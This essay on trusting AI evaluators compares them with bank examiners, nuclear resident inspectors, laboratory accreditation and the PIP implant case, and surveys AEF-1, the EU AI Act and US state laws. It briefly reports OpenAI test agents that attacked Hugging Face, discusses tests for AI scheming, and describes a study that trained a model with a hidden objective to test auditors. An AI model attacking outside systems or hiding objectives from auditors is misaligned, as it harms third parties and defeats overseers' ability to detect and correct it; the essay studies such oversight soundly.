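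*Noisy Experts?* (2024), by Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, used detailed US supervisory data and found that an examiner's identity helped predict a bank's rating even when the bank's financial condition was the same. These differences between examiners had lasting effects on how much capital banks held and how much they lent. Much of the disagreement came from judgements of management quality, which on average accounted for about half of a bank's overall rating. Replacing examiners with a simple formula made predictions of a bank's health worse, but moderate limits on their discretion could improve those predictions.

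So it matters who the examiner is, even where the law guarantees access and the agency owns the files. It probably matters more in AI evaluation, which has no common rating scale and relies even more on judgement. Limiting how long each reviewer can cover a company would at least stop one person's blind spots from shaping every report on it.

Research on supervisors who move to banks is more reassuring than the Bansal case. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced careers through a large sample of published CVs. They found that more supervisors moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what one would expect if supervisors went easy on banks in exchange for jobs. The researchers think banks were paying for knowledge of complicated rules. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial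 Regulators*, found that measures of a financial firm's risk fell after it hired someone from a regulator.

Both studies report averages, which could hide a few corrupt bargains. Someone who knows the rules well can also help an employer satisfy them without making it much safer. Still, the results are a reason to prefer a cooling-off period of about a year to a permanent ban.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

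The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also stations inspectors permanently at the sites it regulates. Its rules require a plant to give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the usual identity, security and radiation checks. This is close to the "employee-like access" that Amodei and Altman promised, except that the plant cannot withdraw it. The plant must also provide office space, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

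Under a long-standing NRC policy, an inspector may stay at one site for no more than seven years. Outsiders can check a fixed limit more easily than periodic rotation, and nobody has to accuse an inspector of growing too friendly before replacing them. The limit doesn't guarantee good inspections. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, although the NRC had resident inspectors there.

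Seven years would be far too long for an evaluator to stay at an AI company, where a model may be obsolete within a year. Two years might give the evaluator time to learn the systems and then train a successor.

### What governments can demand from AI companies

Some people who study bank regulation are sceptical of the bank comparison. Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force it to change its management and, in extreme cases, close it. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), Hill thought that evaluators would look much like an internal compliance department if an AI company could choose them and ignore their conclusions. She also acknowledged that bank supervisors had failed to prevent major collapses, and that continuous supervision is costly and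 may favour large firms.

Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and tests unreleased models, agreed that evaluators have no veto. He said they can find risks the developer missed and force an informed decision before release.

Payment also differs. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it from the inside, and expects each company to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. A bank also pays fees for its own supervision, but it can't avoid them by dismissing the examiner. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A compulsory levy on all frontier companies, paid to a body that assigns the evaluators, would come close to the OCC's arrangement.

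The European Commission has the strongest powers of any public body that tests AI models. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets it evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance with the law when the company's documents don't settle the matter, or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rely on voluntary agreements with companies.

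| | OCC at a large bank | European Commission | UK and US institutes | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Federal law | AI Act | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary commitment |
| Who chooses the people | OCC | Commission, which may appoint outside experts | The institutes | METR; any right of Anthropic to object is unconfirmed |
| If the company refuses access | Enforcement action, and possible prosecution for obstruction | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No legal penalty | No legal penalty |
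| Power over the product | Can stop an activity | Can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market | None | None |

The Commission's power has two large gaps compared with a bank examiner's. Article 92 covers access to models but does not station anyone inside the company, so the Commission may never hear the remark from which it could learn what to test. The Act also generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, whereas a bank can't withhold a loan from an examiner by calling it an experiment. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a company in that position could argue that the Commission had no right to examine them.

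Voluntary agreements have nevertheless survived changes of staff. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and a new administration renamed the institute that June. In September, both companies said they were still working with it on the security of their systems. This is evidence against the prediction that trust has to start again from nearly nothing, though a company has good reasons to cooperate with its own government whoever is in charge. The agreements could lapse if those reasons disappeared.

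Legal powers can weaken too. *Ready or not, bank examination is changing for good* (Campbell, 2026) describes a proposal by US regulators to reshape CAMELS, the system they use to rate a bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that these could obstruct the oversight needed as AI increases the risks. An examiner may keep the same post and access while new leaders at the agency decide that fewer problems are worth raising.

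The Commission has the right to appoint outside experts, so it could combine legal access with the skills of existing evaluators. It could appoint Daniel, for example, if he were independent of the company. Ruth's successor would then have to give him access to the model even if they had never met, and the Commission would keep his findings if he left. He could also suggest written questions for the Commission to send, and the Commission could fine the company for an incorrect or misleading answer.

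## Accreditation, standards and reputation: trust placed in an organisation

Private evaluators have none of the legal powers of a bank examiner or the European Commission. If Daniel leaves the evaluator he works for, Ruth's company and the readers of the evaluator's reports will soon depend on people they have never met. They may still trust the evaluator because it has a good reputation to protect or because an outside body has checked how it works.

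### What a good name is worth

Someone who plans to leave an organisation next year may still have a reason to protect its name. The American economist David Kreps offered one in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990). In his model, customers deal with a firm only while it has a clean record. Each owner runs the firm for a short time and then sells it to a buyer who pays for the name, so an owner who cheats has nothing left to sell.

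Suppose an evaluation firm earns its owner 10 units a year as long as people trust it. One lenient report would bring in 30 that year, but everyone would find out and the firm would never work again. Income a year from now counts for 0.9 as much as income today, because the owner is impatient and the business might end for other reasons. Staying honest is then worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, which is more than the 30 from the lenient report. In general, honesty is worth at least as much as leniency if *h*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *c*, where *h* is the yearly income from honesty, *c* is the income from one lenient report and *δ* is the weight on next year's income. With *h* = 10 and *c* = 30, this holds if *δ* is at least two-thirds.

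Even an owner who retires at the end of the year gains more from honesty than from taking the 30. A buyer who expects the same income and the same chance to resell will pay 100 for the firm next year, which is worth 90 today. Honesty therefore brings the retiring owner 10 + 90 = 100, the same as it brings an owner who stays for ever.

The condition fails if the future is worth too little to the owner, for example because a company is about to end the evaluator's access whatever the evaluator writes. It also fails if a lenient report is unlikely to be discovered. Suppose the probability of discovery is *p*. A lenient report gains the owner 20 and risks a future worth 90, so honesty is the better choice only if 90*p* is at least 20, which requires a *p* of at least about 0.22. At 0.1, the expected loss is only 9. The probability may well be that low in AI evaluation, where a reassuring report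 can be wrong for years without anyone noticing.

Kreps also assumed that a cheated customer decides whether to return to the firm. But an AI company usually chooses its own evaluator, and the public bears much of the harm from a lenient report, so a reputation for leniency could attract business. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could try another.

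METR is a nonprofit, so nobody can sell its name and keep the money. Its staff still benefit from the name, which attracts donations and helps them find their next job. But if that job is at an AI company, the company's opinion of them may matter more than METR's name. Kreps's argument fits Apollo Research better. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which can have shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose.

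Steven Tadelis, in *What's in a Name?* (1999), studied a market in which customers can't see when a name changes hands. He found no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. If only good firms bought them, customers would trust every such name, and bad firms would want to buy them too. Staff turnover can also change who is behind a name, without a sale. METR would keep its name if everyone who had earned its reputation left, and readers might not notice for several reports. They are more likely to notice if each report lists the people who did the work, as the Frontier Risk Report did.

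When a name collapses, as Arthur Andersen's did, everyone who shares it suffers, which gives colleagues a reason to check one another's work.

### How accreditation works

Accreditation gives people a reason to trust a laboratory even if they know nothing about its past. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or DAkkS in Germany, formally recognises that an organisation is competent and impartial in a specified kind of assessment. EU law allows each member state only one such body, and accreditation bodies from different countries evaluate one another. They work from international standards published by ISO and the IEC.

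| Standard | Who has to meet it | What they do | Nearest equivalent in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Assess the organisations in the rows below | None yet |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examine something, such as a lift, and judge its condition | METR's reviews of a company's monitoring |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Measure something by a set method, such as lead in drinking water | Running a fixed set of hacking tasks on a model |
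| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Decide whether a product meets a standard and issue a certificate | A certificate that a model meets a safety standard, which no accredited body yet issues |

Suppose Daniel's evaluator applies for accreditation as a laboratory that tests how well models can hack computer networks. It first has to define its scope, the exact tests the accreditation would cover, because a laboratory that is good at testing for hacking may not be good at testing in biology. The accreditation body reads the evaluator's procedures and sends a team that includes someone who knows the field.

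The assessment team goes through old files, questions staff and watches them carry out a test, which accreditors call witnessing. The team may find that staff skip a step even though the manual describes it correctly. It lists whatever falls short, and the evaluator has to correct it. People who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to grant accreditation, so an assessor who gets on well with Daniel can't award it alone.

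Accreditation bodies keep checking an organisation after accrediting it. Under ISO/IEC 17011, a full cycle lasts at most five years, normally with no more than two years between visits. UKAS makes a surveillance visit every year and repeats the full assessment every fourth year. An accreditation body can make an extra visit after a complaint, and can suspend or withdraw accreditation for all or part of the scope.

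An accredited organisation must also tell the accreditation body without delay about significant changes, including changes in ownership, top management and key personnel. If Daniel was the only person able to design the hacking tests, the accreditation body might ask for his successor's qualifications, watch the successor work, or suspend accreditation for those tests until someone could design them. No outside body has to make such checks when a reviewer leaves METR or Apollo.

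Other requirements make a handover easier. A laboratory's records must contain enough detail for someone to repeat a test under conditions as close as possible to the original, and identify who did each part. Daniel's successor could therefore rerun his tests, although the records might not explain why he had chosen them. Under ISO/IEC 17065, someone who did not evaluate a product must decide whether to certify it, which resembles the second signature on Chinese audit reports.

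### Where named people still matter

Accreditation reduces an organisation's dependence on particular people but does not end it. Under the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, an inspection body must have a technical manager with overall responsibility for its inspections and a named deputy to stand in when that manager is away. Experienced colleagues must also monitor the inspectors, normally by watching them at work.

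China's national accreditation service, CNAS, also approves individual signatories. Only an approved signatory may sign a laboratory report that carries the CNAS mark, and only in the fields CNAS has approved them for. If a small laboratory's only signatory for a field resigns, it can't issue such reports in that field until CNAS approves someone else. The laboratory depends heavily on one person, but this differs from guanxi because any qualified person can take over without the leaver having to introduce them to the laboratory's customers.

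The accreditation body's assessors have friends and former colleagues too. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between many current evaluators and the staff of frontier companies. An assessor who knew enough to judge Daniel's tests might well be a competitor or an old friend. The body could look for assessors in universities or neighbouring fields such as computer security, but they would know less about frontier models.

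Accreditation would also cover only the evaluator, so Ruth's company would have no duty to tell anyone that she had left. Her successor could look up the evaluator's accreditation, so the successor's trust in Daniel might not start near zero. But accreditation wouldn't lead the successor to send Daniel a log he had not requested.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants in many countries. Under European rules, it needed an outside organisation to approve its quality system before its implants could carry the CE mark. It hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, which means that a national authority had designated it to do such work. PIP was supposed to use medical-grade silicone gel, but for years it filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel.

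TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt*, TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures, French government inspectors found the unauthorised gel. By then, at least 300,000 women had PIP implants, by most estimates.

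A French court convicted Mas and four of his managers of fraud in 2013, but TÜV Rheinland's responsibility was harder to settle. The EU Court held that, under the rules of the time, a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect devices or examine business records, but had to act on any evidence that a device might not comply. In 2021, a Paris appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

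None of this required a friendship between Mas and an auditor. Patients relied on the mark, though most had probably never heard of TÜV Rheinland. The firm dates from 1872 and had a valuable reputation to protect, but a reputation mainly deters people from wrongdoing they know about and gives auditors much less reason to look for fraud they don't suspect.

A personal tie might even have helped. Several of PIP's managers knew about the gel, and one of them might have told an auditor they trusted, as Ruth told Daniel about the log. But their jobs depended on Mas, so they might well have kept quiet anyway.

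The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires surprise audits at least once every five years, with tests of product samples. It also generally bars a lead auditor from attending audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Surprise visits and product tests would have made PIP's fraud much harder. Rotation might have brought in a more suspicious auditor, but the new auditor would still have had to look at the purchase records.

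An AI evaluator that examines only the policies and logs a company selects could be deceived in the same way. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as one option for AI companies. An evaluator could pick a week at random, ask for every log from it, and compare their volume with the company's records of computing use. Auditors could have similarly compared the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it sold.

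### What exists for AI evaluators

AI evaluation has no equivalent of UKAS. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that there are no criteria or institutions for accrediting AI evaluators. Evaluators do have a voluntary standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which dates from December 2025.

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) explains that an evaluator needs at least open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. The company under evaluation may not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. Evaluators publish their answers to a checklist, which METR and Transluce have used. Transluce plans to use it again for its pilot at OpenAI.

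SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, helped write AEF-1 and follows some stricter rules of its own. It keeps one set of test tasks private and compares the results with those from its other tasks, to check whether a model saw the others in training. It discloses in every public report whether it received funding for the work, and states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. A new employee could follow all these rules on their first day, and none of the rules depends on who SecureBio's contact at the AI company is.

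The main weakness of AEF-1 is that evaluators fill in the checklist themselves. Transluce's *Governance* page states that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so some of the organisations that wrote the standard also judge whether they have met it. These organisations also share people. Bak-Coleman points out that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was previously a founding adviser to Transluce.

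Bak-Coleman also found that the rule on control has a gap: it does not expressly cover a competitor of the company under evaluation. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. The public announcements do not indicate that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

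Adan and colleagues raise the more basic problem that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator has enough access. They argue that independence also requires being able to repeat tests and keep working over time. Across twelve African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises, they found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control resources such as computing, funding and model access had at most partial independence. METR is in a similar position because it can choose its questions at Anthropic but depends on the company for access. Accreditation would not change that unless the law also required companies to admit accredited evaluators.

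The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, asks for some of the missing protection. It says AI companies should not retaliate against evaluators over unwelcome findings, and evaluators should have funding they can count on if a company turns against them. It also calls for conditions like these to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". AEF-1 partly standardizes and codifies such conditions, but nobody enforces it.

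The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is trying to make outside audits of frontier AI universal. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, launched it in January. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper by Brundage and more than thirty others, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

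The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe a model is. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI. That seems a realistic start, but TÜV Rheinland's visits to PIP were much closer to the bottom of such a scale than to the top. An AAL-1 auditor might not be able to catch a company determined to hide something.

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code goes further than AEF-1 by creating demand for evaluators, because signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models that pose systemic risks. Exceptions apply if, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. An official list of qualified evaluators would make the second exception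 harder to use.

The European Commission's AI Office has begun to define who is suitable as an outside evaluator. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposed scoring system at a workshop in July 2026. Evaluators would need to have expertise in the risk they test for and be free from the company's managerial, financial or operational influence. The office published a report on the discussion in October, but the office's views may still change. Expertise belongs largely to individual staff, so an evaluator's good score could be out of date if two or three of them left. The office could adopt the accreditors' rule and require evaluators to report such departures.

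Several US states have passed or proposed laws on independent verification organisations, their term for licensed private evaluators. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls. The table, based on the survey by Kalkar and colleagues, lists the main measures.

| Measure | Status | Who recognises the evaluators | Whether AI companies must use one |
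|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | State Government Operations Agency | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | State Department of Consumer Protection, up to five in a pilot | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | No body named; auditors must be competent and financially independent | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | State Attorney General | No |
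| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Yes, very large frontier developers, every six months |

California will recognise evaluators without requiring companies to hire them. Illinois will require companies to hire auditors, though no named body has recognised those auditors. The federal bill would both recognise evaluators and require companies to hire them. Ohio's bill would let the state revoke an evaluator's licence if the evaluator lost its independence or its methods became obsolete, which is closer to accreditation than a permanent licence is.

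In Connecticut, a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it also makes a lenient evaluator more valuable to them. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Letting PIP use its certificate in court against a woman with one of its implants would not have helped her.

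Licensing also doesn't settle who picks the evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. But the Forum is the companies' own industry body, and its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes such assessments as something companies use where appropriate. Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory and let neither the companies nor the evaluators govern the fund. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or lack of qualifications but could not choose its favourite, so a reputation for leniency would no longer bring an evaluator work.

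### Whether it is too early to accredit anyone

A laboratory that measures lead in water can test a sample whose lead content is known and compare its result with those of other laboratories. Nobody has an equivalent sample for scheming, so an accreditor could not easily tell a good scheming test from a bad one. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that showing that an evaluator can apply a method properly does not prove that the method works. They also cite an average of about two months between leading AI labs' model releases. If an accreditor visited once a year, as UKAS does, an AI lab could release about six models between visits.

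Critics could reasonably conclude that accreditation now would preserve weak methods and give the public false confidence. It might also favour the few organisations that can afford the paperwork.

An accreditor can check how an evaluator works before anyone agrees on the best tests. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the first approvals cover expertise and documented quality management, with lighter paperwork for small organisations. They would require validated test methods as these emerged. NIST, the US government's standards institute, takes a similar approach in its *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation*. It plans a general framework that doesn't prescribe particular methods, because the methods are changing so fast. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for the science of AI evaluation, has published guidance for third-party evaluators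 that covers only automated tests.

NIST's caution partly supports the critics, since it confirms that the methods are unsettled. But rapid change is a better argument against requiring a fixed list of tests than against accrediting the organisations that run them. Accreditation bodies in other fields already let some laboratories update their methods within an agreed scope if they validate each change.

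An accreditor can also test evaluators without settling what a perfect evaluation would be. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. An accreditor could use models like this as its known samples. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing such tests into ordinary work where feasible, so that evaluators can't tell which cases are tests.

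This evidence is encouraging but limited. Four teams are too few to set a pass mark, and a flaw that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that develops by itself. Still, the experiment suggests that access can matter as much as skill, so an accreditor should record what each team could see.

The immaturity objection has little force when the problem is staff leaving. Even without a valid test for scheming, an accreditor can already check whether an evaluator has a deputy for each lead reviewer, keeps records that a newcomer can use, and has a second person review the conclusions. The objection is much stronger on the question of whether a model is safe, because an evaluator could do all of this and still rely on a test that misses the danger.

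TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, but patients understandably took the mark as assurance about what was inside the implant. People could misread an AI evaluator's certificate in the same way. Apollo Research has been working towards certification in information security and AI management, which would give companies a reason to trust it with their secrets but would not show that its tests for scheming work. An early certificate for AI evaluators should therefore list the tests that nobody has yet validated, on the same page as the evaluator's name.
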